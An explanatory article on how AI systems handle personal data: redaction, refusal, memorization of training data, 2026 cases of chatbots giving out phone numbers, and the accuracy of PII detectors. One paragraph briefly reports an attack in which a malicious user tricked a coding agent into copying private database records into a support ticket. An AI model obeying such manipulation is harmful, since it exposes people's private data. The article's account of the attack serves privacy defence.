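# Redacting or refusing when AI output contains personal data

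## What can a system do when an answer contains personal data?

Answers from chatbots and AI office assistants often contain facts about real people, such as a customer's phone number in a summary or a stranger's employer in a search result. The operator, meaning the organisation that builds a product on an AI model, has to decide what happens to those facts before anyone reads them. The system can let the data through, replace it with a placeholder, reword the passage or give no answer. The best choice depends largely on whose data it is, how it got into the answer and who will read it.

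### Personal data, PII and the special categories

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data very broadly. Article 4, in *CHAPTER I General provisions*, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, whom it calls the data subject. Identification can be indirect, so "the only dentist in the village" may identify someone as surely as a name does. *What is personal data?*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, gives names, addresses and health records as examples. A phone number is personal data, and so is a note that its owner complains a lot. Information can meet the definition even if it is false. A recital reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals* excludes dead people's data from the law, though member states may make their own rules for it.

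The EU is negotiating its definition of personal data. According to White (2026), in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission proposed that data should not always count as personal just because somebody could use it to identify a person. The member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition, and the European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

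Americans more often speak of personally identifiable information, or PII. The US standards agency, NIST, collects the official definitions in *personally identifiable information*. Most of them cover information that can distinguish or trace someone's identity, either alone or when combined with other information "linked or linkable" to that person. A social security number is PII by itself, while a mother's maiden name becomes PII when combined with such information. An older page from the US General Services Administration, *Personally Identifiable Information (PII)*, adds that the definition is "not anchored to any single category" and calls for a case-by-case assessment.

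Detection software mostly works from a list of data types. OpenAI's model card for its Privacy Filter (2026) lists eight categories, including names, phone numbers, addresses and passwords. Amazon Web Services lists 31 built-in types in *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, including vehicle identification numbers. Neither list includes illnesses. Customers can add to either list, but a product that "removes PII" with the standard settings may leave a diagnosis in place even when it works as designed.

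That gap matters because European law gives a diagnosis more protection than a phone number. *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* prohibits processing data on health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other matters, unless an exception such as explicit consent or medical care applies. "She has type 1 diabetes" is a typical example of health data. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Disclosure* that an inference that indirectly reveals someone's health can also fall into a special category.

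### How the data gets into the answer

In an invented case, Marta Lindqvist writes to a shop about a late delivery, and a clerk asks the shop's support assistant to summarise the complaint. Her message gives her name and phone number, mentions her illness, and includes the address of a neighbour who took in the parcel. The clerk is the user. Marta and the neighbour are data subjects, and the neighbour has never dealt with the shop.

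The simplest route is for the user to supply the data, as when the clerk pastes Marta's message into the assistant. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) cites an analysis of real conversations in which users routinely shared their own medical symptoms, money troubles and relationship problems.

The assistant may also fetch the complaint itself, from a ticket system, a web search or a stored memory of earlier conversations. Retrieval can bring in far more than the task needs. Mireshghallah and Li describe an attack in which a malicious user tricked a coding agent into reading private records from a company's database and writing them into a support ticket. They also show ChatGPT's research tool finding the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Exposing a pet's name can be a security risk because some websites ask for it when a user forgets a password.

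Memorization is a separate route, in which the model reproduces passages or facts from its training data. Marta's number might come out this way if it had appeared on enough web pages. KC and colleagues distinguish memorization from a chatbot's memory feature by whether people can look up and delete the data. They can with a memory feature, which stores what the user said, but not with memorized data, which is in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

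Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 48.4% dealt with memorization. Less than 8% dealt with leaks through agents, inference or the gathering of scattered facts. They call this a misallocation. The count measures only where researchers have worked, so the claim about where people come to harm rests on the incidents and case studies they also collect.

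Finally, the model can produce personal data that nobody gave it, sometimes by inference. *RedacBench* (2026), a test of how well models redact text, cites earlier work in which models inferred people's professions, health and relationships from texts with no explicit identifiers. Marta might mention only a medicine that has to stay cold, and the summary might still read "diabetic customer". KC and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the same mechanism. A cancer survivor who may legally withhold the diagnosis from insurers uses a chatbot to help with an insurance form. Drawing on an earlier conversation, the chatbot drafts answers that mention regular hospital follow-ups but not cancer, and the insurer's software raises the risk rating.

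At other times the model invents information about a person. In *The Right Tool for the Job*, Bellemans, Liao and colleagues (2026) treat such "fabrication" as a privacy threat in its own right and cite the case of a law professor whom ChatGPT falsely accused of sexual harassment. The false claim is still information relating to a real person, but that person has no underlying record to inspect, correct or erase.

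### What the clerk reads

The table follows the summary of Marta's complaint through each response. The shop sells a fridge called the Florence.

| Response | Where it acts | Text the clerk reads |
|---|---|---|
| Pass through | Nowhere | Marta Lindqvist, phone 555-0142, complains that her Florence mini-fridge came four days late. She has type 1 diabetes and keeps her medicine in it. The courier left it with a neighbour at 18 Alder Row. |
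| Mask | Prompt or finished answer | [PERSON_1], phone [PHONE], complains that her Florence mini-fridge came four days late. She has [ILLNESS] and keeps her medicine in it. The courier left it with a neighbour at [ADDRESS]. |
| Rewrite with surrogates | Prompt or finished answer | Karin Holm, phone 555-0187, complains that her Florence mini-fridge came four days late. She has asthma and keeps her medicine in it. The courier left it with a neighbour at 7 Mill Lane. |
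| Rewrite in vaguer terms | Prompt or finished answer | A customer complains that a mini-fridge came four days late. She needs it for health reasons. The courier left it with a neighbour. |
| Refuse | The model's trained behaviour | I can't summarise this complaint, because it contains private details about a customer's health and another person's address. |
| Block | Prompt or finished answer, by outside software | Our privacy filter has withheld this answer. |

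Masking usually takes two steps. A detector, the software that looks for personal data, marks stretches of the text, and then another component puts a placeholder over each one. OpenAI states that its own model only marks text, and that the surrounding system decides whether to mask, remove or replace what was marked, or to send the text to a human reviewer. Masking leaves everything outside the marked stretches unchanged, and *RedactionBench* (2026), another test of redaction, uses this to distinguish masking from rewriting. AWS gives summaries of customer-service conversations as an example of when to mask.

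The model can also do the masking if instructed to. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (2026) includes instructions for a model to replace all PII with placeholders, reason only with the placeholders, and politely refuse if the task can't be done without the real data. However, the model has already received the data by the time it starts masking.

Rewriting changes the wording so that it no longer points to the person. One way is to use a surrogate, a realistic but invented value, but this can mislead the reader. The clerk in the table cannot tell that Karin Holm does not exist, and will ring a wrong number. Vaguer terms don't mislead, but they lose detail. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) sorts each item in a prompt into redact, abstract (make vaguer) or retain. In one set of its results, 142 of 172 names fell under redact, 11 under abstract and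 19 under retain. Locations were needed more often, with 80 of 327 under retain.

Refusing and blocking can look identical on the screen, since both leave the clerk without a summary, but in a refusal the model itself declines because of its training or instructions. It can also decline in part, for instance by summarising the delivery problem and leaving out the illness. The wording of refusals can vary. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a paper on making models forget, lists well over a dozen stock refusals, many of which cite privacy or copyright. Whether the model refuses can also vary. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open model, describes a test in which users tried to draw out information about a nonexistent lawsuit against a private person. The model refused in the vast majority of cases, but results varied a lot with the language and the name.

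Software outside the model can block the whole prompt or answer when the detector marks something on the operator's list. The AWS filter then returns a message the operator wrote in advance. LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking*, the manual for a gateway between applications and models, shows an error that names the type of data detected, such as a credit card number. The software does not assess the request, so if the list includes phone numbers, it blocks Marta's summary even though the clerk needs her number to call her back.

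### Counting misses and false alarms

The masked text in the table assumes a perfect detector. A more realistic one might turn the summary into this:

> [PERSON_1], phone [PHONE], complains that her [PERSON_2] mini-fridge came four days late. She has type 1 diabetes and keeps her medicine in it. The courier left it with a neighbour at [ADDRESS].

The detector missed the illness and mistook the Florence for a woman. Recall and precision measure these two kinds of error. Recall is the share of the personal data in the text that the detector finds. The text held four items (name, phone number, illness, address) and the detector found three, so recall is 3/4, or 75%. Precision is the share of the detector's marks that are personal data. It made four marks and three were right, so precision is also 75%.

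Precision and recall are equal here only because the detector made one error of each kind. Suppose the operator makes the detector more sensitive. It now catches the illness, but it also marks "four days" as a private date and still marks "Florence". Recall rises to 4/4, while precision falls to 4/6, or 67%. OpenAI lets users of Privacy Filter adjust this balance, and warns that both errors can do harm in medical or legal work, because a miss exposes someone and a false alarm can remove a detail that a reviewer needed. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), a comparison of four redaction designs, instead measures the damage from false alarms by counting how many harmless business terms survive.

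Recall also depends on what the tester counts as personal data. If the tester's list has no entry for illness, the detector finds three items out of three in the same faulty summary, a recall of 100%, even though Marta's diabetes is still visible. The GDPR's definition is broader. It covers information relating to a person, which includes Marta's late delivery, and on that reading nearly the whole summary is personal data.

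### Filtering prompts and filtering answers

The same filter can guard against personal data leaking from the user to the system or from the system to the user, depending on where it is placed. Bellemans and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of leakage, and LiteLLM has a setting for each.

A filter on prompts keeps personal data from the model provider, the company that runs the model. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own illness may not want that company to hold the question, and the shop may not want to send it Marta's details. *Redacting Personal Data* argues for masking at this point because somebody must guard every copy of the data and eventually delete it. LiteLLM can do this without the clerk noticing. It can keep the original values, send the model only placeholders, and put the real name and number back into the answer. The provider then never receives Marta's details,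 but the clerk still sees all of them, including the neighbour's address.

A filter on answers protects the data subject from the user. The provider has already received the whole complaint, but the filter controls how much of it the clerk can read. It can also catch a memorized phone number or an invented lawsuit, which a filter on prompts would miss because neither was in the prompt.

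## How does training data about real people end up in answers?

Suppose the shop's AI assistant outputs Marta Lindqvist's phone number, though nobody gave it the number. The model may have memorized the number from web pages in its training data, found it through a web search, or generated digits that happen to be hers. The clerk sees the same number in each case, but the operator can't fix all three cases in the same way.

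### How a model stores a phone number

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large amount of text. After each prediction, training adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. General patterns are enough to predict most text. For example, "neighbour" is a good guess after "the courier left the parcel with a", whoever the customer is. But no general pattern predicts the last four digits of Marta's number, so the model can only get better at predicting them by storing information specific to that number.

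As a rough illustration, assume each digit is one token. A model that was not trained on the number gives each correct digit a probability of about 0.1, so its chance of producing all four is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If repeated exposure raises that probability to 0.9, the chance becomes 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

A model can produce Marta's number even with much weaker memorization. If it gives each correct digit a probability of 0.4, picking tokens at random according to their probabilities produces the four digits only 2.6% of the time. Many tests instead use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. This produces Marta's number every time if each wrong digit is less likely than the right one.

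Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could reproduce personal information from its training data. Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted such information from commercial models in 2023. More recent studies measure how often this happens and what makes it more likely.

### Repetition, model size and the prompt

The clearest evidence on repetition comes from an experiment in *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on web text, and added synthetic biographies containing details such as birthdays, universities and email addresses. Some biographies appeared once and others up to 256 times. The researchers assigned the number of copies at random to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of a text being easy to predict.

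One test checks whether a model predicts the biographies it trained on better than biographies it never saw. A score of 0.5 means the test does no better than guessing, and 1.0 means it separates the two groups perfectly. The largest model scored 0.54 on biographies that appeared once in the training data, 0.65 on those with four copies, 0.90 with 16 and 1.0 with 64.

With the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the biographies less strongly than one trained on 100 billion. Timing also had a large effect. When the biographies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. Putting them in the last quarter made more of them extractable than spreading them evenly. The 8-billion-parameter model needed fewer copies than the smaller one to memorize them.

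Whether a model reproduces a personal detail can depend on how much of the source text is in the prompt. When the prompt contained most of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller dataset supplied missing details with nearly 100% accuracy if the training data had included 16 copies of that biography. It did much worse when the prompt contained only the person's name. Someone who already has most of a document can therefore extract more from a model than someone who has only a name.

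In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested whether models had memorized real personal data. They collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numerical addresses of devices on the internet) from the Pile, a public training dataset. They then prompted Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, with the text that came before each item. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, compared with 2.7% for the smallest, which had 160 million.

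The largest model reproduced 19.6% of the email addresses but only 3% to 5% of the phone numbers, depending on whether the numbers included a country code. Larger models did not consistently reproduce more phone numbers. The models reproduced area codes about five times as often as full numbers. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, also found that extraction increased with model size and repetition.

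### Did the model remember it or guess it?

If the text before an email address names John Smith and his employer, a model can often guess the address without having seen it, so a correct completion doesn't prove memorization. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies counted many such guesses as leaks.

One study tested multilingual models with up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages and measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt. The largest model reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. When it succeeded, the prompt overlapped with the answer by an average of 90% for email addresses and 85% for phone numbers, compared with 50% and 18% when it failed. Many of the reproduced phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. Among prompts with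 little overlap, the success rate was almost zero.

The largest model gave the correct email address in 0.06% of attempts when prompted with a person's name. Across the models, about 80% of the addresses recovered this way were at Gmail, and most followed common patterns such as first name, dot, last name.

This is a good reason to distrust leak counts that don't account for what was in the prompt. Memorization still isn't negligible, because Hubble's randomized biographies show a strong effect of repetition that guessing can't explain. The studies suggest that a phone number on a single web page is unlikely to come out when someone asks for it using the owner's name, while a detail that appears dozens of times is much more likely to.

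If a model correctly guesses John Smith's address, he may find that just as unwelcome as if the model had memorized it, but deleting his address from the training data won't prevent a correct guess.

These models are all small by current standards, and researchers chose them because their training data is public. Subramani and colleagues note that most modern models don't have open training data. So outsiders can't run the same check on ChatGPT or Gemini, and a real number in one of their answers is hard to trace.

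### The phone numbers that chatbots gave out in 2026

In May 2026, the journalist Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* that chatbots were giving out real people's phone numbers. *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) describes one of these cases, in which a software developer in Israel started getting customer service calls because Gemini was giving out his number. The callers evidently wanted a business, so the number was real but attached to the wrong party. Novak calls it an "assumption" that such numbers come from training data.

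Guo also covered research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva on how people can use chatbots to find individuals' personal information. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026) described the research as ongoing.

Novak then asked five chatbots for his own number. ChatGPT gave him one that he had used for many years before moving to Australia, along with a former address. He recognised both, so the data was real. He thinks it came from a PDF of a freedom-of-information request he made in 2016, and he says ChatGPT did a search. Live search is therefore the most likely route, although the same document could also have been in the training data. When he asked for another number for Matt Novak in California, ChatGPT gave him the number of a different Matt Novak in the Los Angeles area. The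 other four chatbots declined to give his number.

The case of a 39-year-old Spanish engineer is harder to explain. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) identifies him only as Fernando and reports that he received at least eight misdirected calls or messages between August and October. The first came from an online pharmacy customer who wanted a refund. She sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, a Google model, gave his number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. Others wanted a used mountain bike, a delivery of mangoes or a car wash. Most of the cases Fernando could trace came from Gemini Flash, but a Russian man looking for work as a cook got the number from ChatGPT.

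One woman wrote to Fernando, a stranger, to ask about laser treatment for menopause symptoms, and he could see her name and profile photo. Gemini or ChatGPT may have had no health data about her, but a wrong phone number led her to disclose some to him.

The screenshot shows that Gemini attached Fernando's number to the wrong business. The source of the number is still unknown. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) gives two experts' explanations. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks the number may have appeared on commercial pages that went into the training data. Fernando has had the line only since 2021 and suspects that it once belonged to a company. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor in Valencia, suggests that the models may have made the number up. Language models don't produce perfectly random digits, so some combinations can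 recur.

Google also called it a possible hallucination, an invented answer. A conventional web search for the number found nothing, which makes live search a less likely source but doesn't rule out an old page in the training data. Both experts' explanations predict the repetition, so it doesn't help decide between them.

### Why the cause changes the remedy

An exact-match filter compares an answer with the training data, or with a list of protected text, and blocks any match. It can stop a model from reciting a page that contains Marta's name and number, although the block may itself reveal that the page was in the data. But it can't check whether a number belongs to the business beside it. If the model gives Fernando's number as the pharmacy's and no training page linked the two, the filter has no passage to match.

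The operator could put the bare number on a list and block it everywhere. That would help Fernando only after he complained, and it would also block the number when he wanted an assistant to use it.

The table compares three possible responses. The column on masking assumes that the detector finds every phone number.

| How the number got there | Block passages copied from training data | Mask every phone number | Delete the number from training data and retrain |
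|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized with the owner's name | Works if the wording matches | Works | Usually works |
| Found by live search | Misses it, unless the page was also in the training data | Works | No effect |
| Memorized, then attached to the wrong business | Misses the false link | Works, but also hides businesses' correct numbers | Usually works |
| Invented, but belongs to someone | Misses it | Works, but also hides businesses' correct numbers | No effect |

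Masking every number looks best in the table, but a customer who asks how to reach a pharmacy needs its number. For such questions, the operator could let the assistant give a number only if it appears on the business's own website. This would have kept Fernando's number out of the answer whether the models had memorized it or made it up, but it would not help Novak, whose old number really was his.

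Petrini says the GDPR lets Fernando ask Google and OpenAI to remove his number. A separate legal question is whether a model that has memorized such data itself counts as personal data. The companies could fairly easily add the number to a filter, but removing it from the model is much harder.

### Removing personal data from the model

Developers can remove duplicate documents before training. Wei and colleagues call this deduplication a best practice but don't measure its effect separately. Their repetition scores suggest it could help a lot, since separation was perfect with 64 copies but little better than guessing with one.

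Deduplication gives less protection to someone whose details appear on many pages in different words. Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrased biographies, and those models could still supply the personal details. At high levels of repetition, the larger of these models answered prompts containing only a name more accurately than the model trained on exact copies. An exact-match filter can also miss reworded details, because a model can output a fact it has learned in a sentence that appears nowhere in the training data.

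Scrubbing means deleting or replacing personal data in the training text. Subramani and colleagues explain that detectors based on AI models are too slow for datasets of this size, so developers mostly search for fixed patterns, such as ten digits laid out like a phone number. Their improved detector marked 1,275,862 strings in the Pile as phone numbers without a country code. From a manually checked sample, they estimate that 278,332 of these were phone numbers, a precision of about 22%. The equivalent precision for email addresses is 77%.

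One false alarm they mention is 2147483647, a programming constant that begins with a Dallas area code. A developer who deleted everything the detector marked would damage a lot of harmless text. The researchers didn't measure recall, so it is unknown how many real phone numbers the detector missed.

Unlearning tries to remove particular data from a finished model without retraining it from the start. Wei and colleagues tested three methods on their largest model. The goal was to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on the chosen biographies, while leaving the rest of its knowledge intact. None of the methods achieved this, and all three damaged the model's memory of similar biographies that the researchers wanted to keep.

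Deleting the data and retraining is the most thorough option, but even this can have side effects for other people. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, studied fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, as the shop might do with old complaints. The study's dataset contained each email address only once, so deduplication would not have removed any.

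The researchers found which addresses the fine-tuned model would reproduce, deleted them from the dataset and fine-tuned the original model again. Those addresses stopped appearing, but the new model reproduced others that the first had not. The same 25,000 prompts stopped producing new addresses after four rounds, though different prompts might still have produced some. The first model had already nearly memorized the newly exposed addresses. If the shop deletes Marta's complaint and retrains, it could expose another customer.

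Adding people's data can have a similar effect. When the researchers added more addresses to the dataset, the model reproduced up to about 7.5 times as many of the original addresses.

An address can also surface later, when a developer trains the model on other text containing similar names. The researchers found 177 addresses that passed an earlier check and then leaked this way. When they removed the text with overlapping names and repeated that stage of training, all but ten stopped leaking.

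## How accurately can software find personal data in text?

Developers can't remove every personal detail from a model, so operators also need detectors that catch such details in prompts and answers. Detectors find almost all email addresses but do much worse on street addresses, unusual names, and numbers with no nearby words to explain them. A detector with a published score of 97% can therefore miss a lot of the personal data in customers' messages to a shop.

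### Patterns, name taggers and hybrids

The simplest detectors search for fixed patterns, like those developers use to scrub training data. These are usually written as regular expressions (regex), a notation for describing strings of characters. Patterns can also include nearby words. *Redacting Personal Data*, the November 2026 comparison of four designs, uses a pattern that masks a date only after "DOB" or "Date of birth", which leaves employment dates readable. Presidio, a widely used open-source tool originally developed by Microsoft, has a rule that marks every date. *SurrogateShield* (2026) found that Presidio's precision on birth dates was only 51%.

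A checksum can rule out some false alarms. Card issuers use the Luhn algorithm to calculate the last digit of a card number from the other digits. To check a number, the detector doubles every second digit, moving left from the second-last, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. The sum of all the resulting digits, including those not doubled, must be a multiple of 10. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30, so it passes. About one in ten random numbers also passes.

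Checksums can also cause misses. A card number with one mistyped digit fails the check but still reveals almost all of the real number. The detector in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) therefore marks anything the text presents as a card number and leaves the checksum to later software.

Researchers often combine precision (P) and recall (R) into one score, F1 = 2PR/(P + R). The over-sensitive detector that found everything in Marta's summary (100% recall) at 67% precision would have an F1 of 80%. Pattern-matching rules score very well on items with a strict format. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports F1 scores between 95.5% and 100% on Russian data for rules that find items such as email addresses and bank card numbers.

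Names have no fixed format, so developers use named-entity recognition (NER), in which a model learns from labelled text to mark people, places and organisations. An NER model can use the surrounding words to mark "Greta Fontaine" as a person, even if the name wasn't in its training text. It can also wrongly mark "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. Hybrid tools use patterns to find numbers and addresses, and NER to find names. One hybrid, Presidio, also supports checksums and context words.

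*Redacting Personal Data* tested regex alone, Presidio, and two leaner hybrids on 100 synthetic CVs. The CVs contained 900 items of personal data to remove and 600 business terms, such as skills and employers, to keep. All four designs received the applicant's name in advance and searched for it directly.

| Design | Personal data caught | Business terms kept | Median time per CV |
|---|---|---|---|
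| Regex only | 88.9% | 100% | 0.20 ms |
| Presidio | 100% | 100% | 37.59 ms |
| Presidio for names, regex for the rest | 100% | 100% | 30.23 ms |
| NER model alone for names, regex for the rest | 100% | 100% | 13.48 ms |

The language model took about nine seconds to respond to the masked text, and even Presidio added only 0.41% to that wait, so speed is a poor reason to rely on regex alone.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look. Regex missed 100 items, all names of people the applicants gave as references. Those names came from a list of only five, so the test shows that the NER model could find five names. The researchers also wrote a list of words, including "jack", that the software should never treat as people. They expect all four designs to miss some items in longer, messier text.

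### How Privacy Filter labels a text

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a personal data detector small enough to run on a laptop. OpenAI made it from a language model by replacing the part that outputs words with one that outputs labels, and by letting the model use the text on both sides of each token instead of only the text before it. Privacy Filter labels the whole text in one pass, which is much faster than writing out a masked copy token by token.

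The model gives each token one of 33 labels. Each of its eight categories, such as names or phone numbers, has four labels, which mark a token as the beginning, middle or end of an item, or as the whole item. The remaining label means "not personal data". If each word in "Marta Lindqvist complained" is one token, the correct labels are "begin name", "end name" and "not personal data".

The model gives every label a probability for each token. Taking the most probable label for each token can produce a sequence that makes no sense. In a simplified example, "Marta" gets 0.50 for begin, 0.30 for single and 0.20 for none, while "Lindqvist" gets 0.45 for none, 0.40 for end and 0.15 for single. The most probable labels are "begin, none", which mark the start of a name but not its end.

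A Viterbi decoder instead finds the best sequence that obeys the rules:

| Permitted sequence | What the detector marks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| begin, end | Marta Lindqvist | 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 |
| single, none | Marta | 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 |
| none, none | Nothing | 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.09 |
| single, single | Marta and Lindqvist, as two names | 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.045 |
| none, single | Lindqvist | 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03 |

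The best sequence is "begin, end", so the detector marks the full name. A long text has too many possible sequences to list, so the decoder works through the text one token at a time and, for each label the token could have, keeps only the best sequence ending in that label.

Six settings change the scores for steps such as starting a marked stretch or staying in unmarked text. An operator who wants fewer false alarms can favour staying in unmarked text. If that multiplied the score of "none, none" by 2.5, the score would rise to 0.225, higher than that of the correct sequence, and the software would miss Marta's name. Moving the settings the other way raises recall.

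OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter contains what looks like a false alarm. In an example of a masked business email, the model has hidden the date of a product launch along with the sender's name and phone number. The date category is only for dates that identify a private person, and a launch date doesn't.

### Why 98% recall can fall to 58%

In its model card, OpenAI reports a token-level recall of 0.981 and F1 of 0.974 on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic dataset in six languages, after correcting some of the dataset's labels. The card also includes a harder test in English. Some of the test's sentences put a clue before the value, as in "This is my home landline number", others put the clue after it, and a third set contains only the value.

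| Recall by type of data | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| Name | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Account number | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.797 |
| Phone number | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Date | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Password or other secret | 0.708 | 0.416 | 0.361 |
| Address | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |
| Overall, including web addresses | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |

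Nobody can reliably recognise a bare string of digits as a phone number, so some of these misses are unavoidable. But bare values do occur in ordinary chats. If the shop's assistant asks Marta for her number, she may reply with only the digits, and a filter that checks each message separately won't have the question as a clue. The result for addresses is more worrying, because the model missed more than half of them even when the clue came first.

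Small differences in recall matter more when a text contains several items. Suppose a complaint contains five, and the detector's misses are independent of each other. The chance that it catches all five is the recall multiplied by itself five times:

- At a recall of 0.98, the chance is 0.98⁵, or about 90%.
- At 0.863, it is about 48%.
- At 0.584, it is about 7%.

So even a detector with 98% recall would leave something exposed in one complaint out of ten. In reality, misses tend to cluster, because an odd format or an unfamiliar language can make the detector miss several items in the same text. At the same average recall, clustering means that fewer complaints expose anything, but those that do expose more.

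Unusual formatting also lowers accuracy. OpenAI tested the model on nine kinds, including numbers written as words and values with line breaks in the middle. Recall ranged from 0.63 to 0.98, and precision from 0.27 to 0.95. Precision fell partly because fragments of a split value can look like names. When a writer gave an account number a nickname and later revealed the number under that nickname, the model missed the number more often the further apart the two were.

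### Who decides what counts as a hit?

OpenAI's 0.974 depends partly on how it corrected the dataset. OpenAI first used simple rules to remove labels that were clearly wrong, such as those on placeholder text. It then looked at stretches of text that Privacy Filter had marked but the dataset had not labeled. GPT-5.4, a general OpenAI model, classified about 10,000 of them as personal data, and OpenAI stopped counting these as false alarms. That raised precision from 0.940 to 0.968.

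Human reviewers checked 100 of those 10,000 decisions and agreed with all of them, but with a sample that small, the error rate could still be about 3%. OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 examine labelled items that Privacy Filter had missed, but GPT-5.4 agreed with the human reviewers only 85% of the time, so OpenAI didn't change those labels. Neither check could reveal personal data that both the dataset and Privacy Filter had missed, so the true recall may be lower than 0.981. The corrections raised the F1 only from 0.960 to 0.974, so they don't explain the gap between the benchmark and the test with clues.

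Labels can make a much bigger difference. Hsu and Berlin at Cisco wrote detailed definitions of 12 types of data and had a language model use them to relabel two datasets. For five types of number in one dataset, including passport and social security numbers, this removed more than half of the original labels. In one sentence, someone was told to bring "YV9022888", which the dataset had labelled as a passport number although the sentence didn't mention a passport.

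Cisco's own detector found 92% of the social security numbers when scored against the new labels, but the same output scored 24% against the original labels. The new labels weren't always better, however. Two language models from other companies reviewed a sample of the disagreements in this dataset and agreed with the new labels about 70% of the time.

The study also tested detectors under more realistic conditions. Hsu and Berlin adjusted each detector until, for each type of data, it raised false alarms in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations, then measured recall. At that setting, Privacy Filter found about 95% of the phone numbers and 99% of the email addresses in one of the datasets, whichever labels they used. This is good evidence that it detects ordinary contact details well.

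SPY, a synthetic dataset of medical and legal questions, uses a narrower definition of personal data and labels only the data of the person asking. If Marta asks a question, her phone number should be marked, but marking her neighbour's address counts as a false positive. Before fine-tuning on SPY, Privacy Filter had a precision of 0.414 and an F1 of 0.545. Fine-tuning on 1% of the training data raised the F1 to 0.879, and 10% raised it to 0.962.

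Part of that improvement came from learning SPY's definition of personal data. Fine-tuning is useful for an operator with its own rules, but an operator that copied SPY's rules would train its detector to ignore neighbours' personal data. *GLiNER Guard* does not report precision on SPY because the labels make that measure unfair.

Even recall on SPY varies between studies of the same model, OpenAI's Privacy Filter. OpenAI reports 0.795 before fine-tuning, while *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), a paper about a competing detector, reports 0.64 to 0.67. OpenAI counted tokens, whereas *GLiNER2-PII* counted only items with exactly the right start and end.

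### Can larger models do better?

An operator can also use a general language model to detect personal data. The prompt tells the model to list all the personal data in a text, and ordinary software then searches the text for each listed string. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested this method with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and compared it with smaller detectors. These included GLiNER, which takes category names as input, so a shop could add "illness" without retraining it.

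| F1, requiring exact boundaries | General synthetic text | Customer support | Medical questions (SPY) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.431 | 0.430 | 0.273 |
| GLiNER | 0.577 | 0.349 | 0.498 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.855 | 0.596 | 0.464 |
| GPT-4o | 0.543 | 0.420 | 0.702 |

No detector performs best in every case. On customer support text, Privacy Filter's F1 was above 0.9 for email addresses and phone numbers but only 0.39 for names and 0.30 for addresses. A shop that uses it on complaints will probably have trouble detecting the names and addresses that identify Marta and her neighbour.

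Larger models have a clearer advantage on sensitive data. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages, with 51 types of data. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest F1 at 0.636, followed by GPT-4.1 at 0.597, Privacy Filter at 0.512, GLiNER at 0.320 and Presidio at 0.195.

Claude found 77% of the items in a group of sensitive types that included health, religion and birth dates, while Presidio found 7%. Claude found 84% of partial items, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, compared with 2% for Presidio. Privacy Filter, which has no category for illness, found 57% of the sensitive group, but much of that came from its broad account-number category. Vats and colleagues caution that their generated records may state health and religion more plainly than real people do.

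A large model can also write out the whole masked text. In *PRvL*, Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025) compared an NER model with several large models working this way. Their best large model, which they had trained for the task, caught 98.1% of the personal data, and the NER model caught 98.2%. The large model raised fewer false alarms, with a precision of 97.3% against 90.7%. But it chose the wrong type of placeholder about 3,000 times, against 195 for the NER model. Such errors matter when the type decides what gets masked, as when a shop masks card numbers but lets phone numbers through.

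All of them did worse on English text from a dataset that the researchers had not used for training. GPT-4, with masked examples in its prompt, had the highest recall at 78%, compared with 74% for the NER model. In Spanish and Italian, the NER model still found about 90% of the personal data but also masked a lot of harmless text. The large models lost much less precision.

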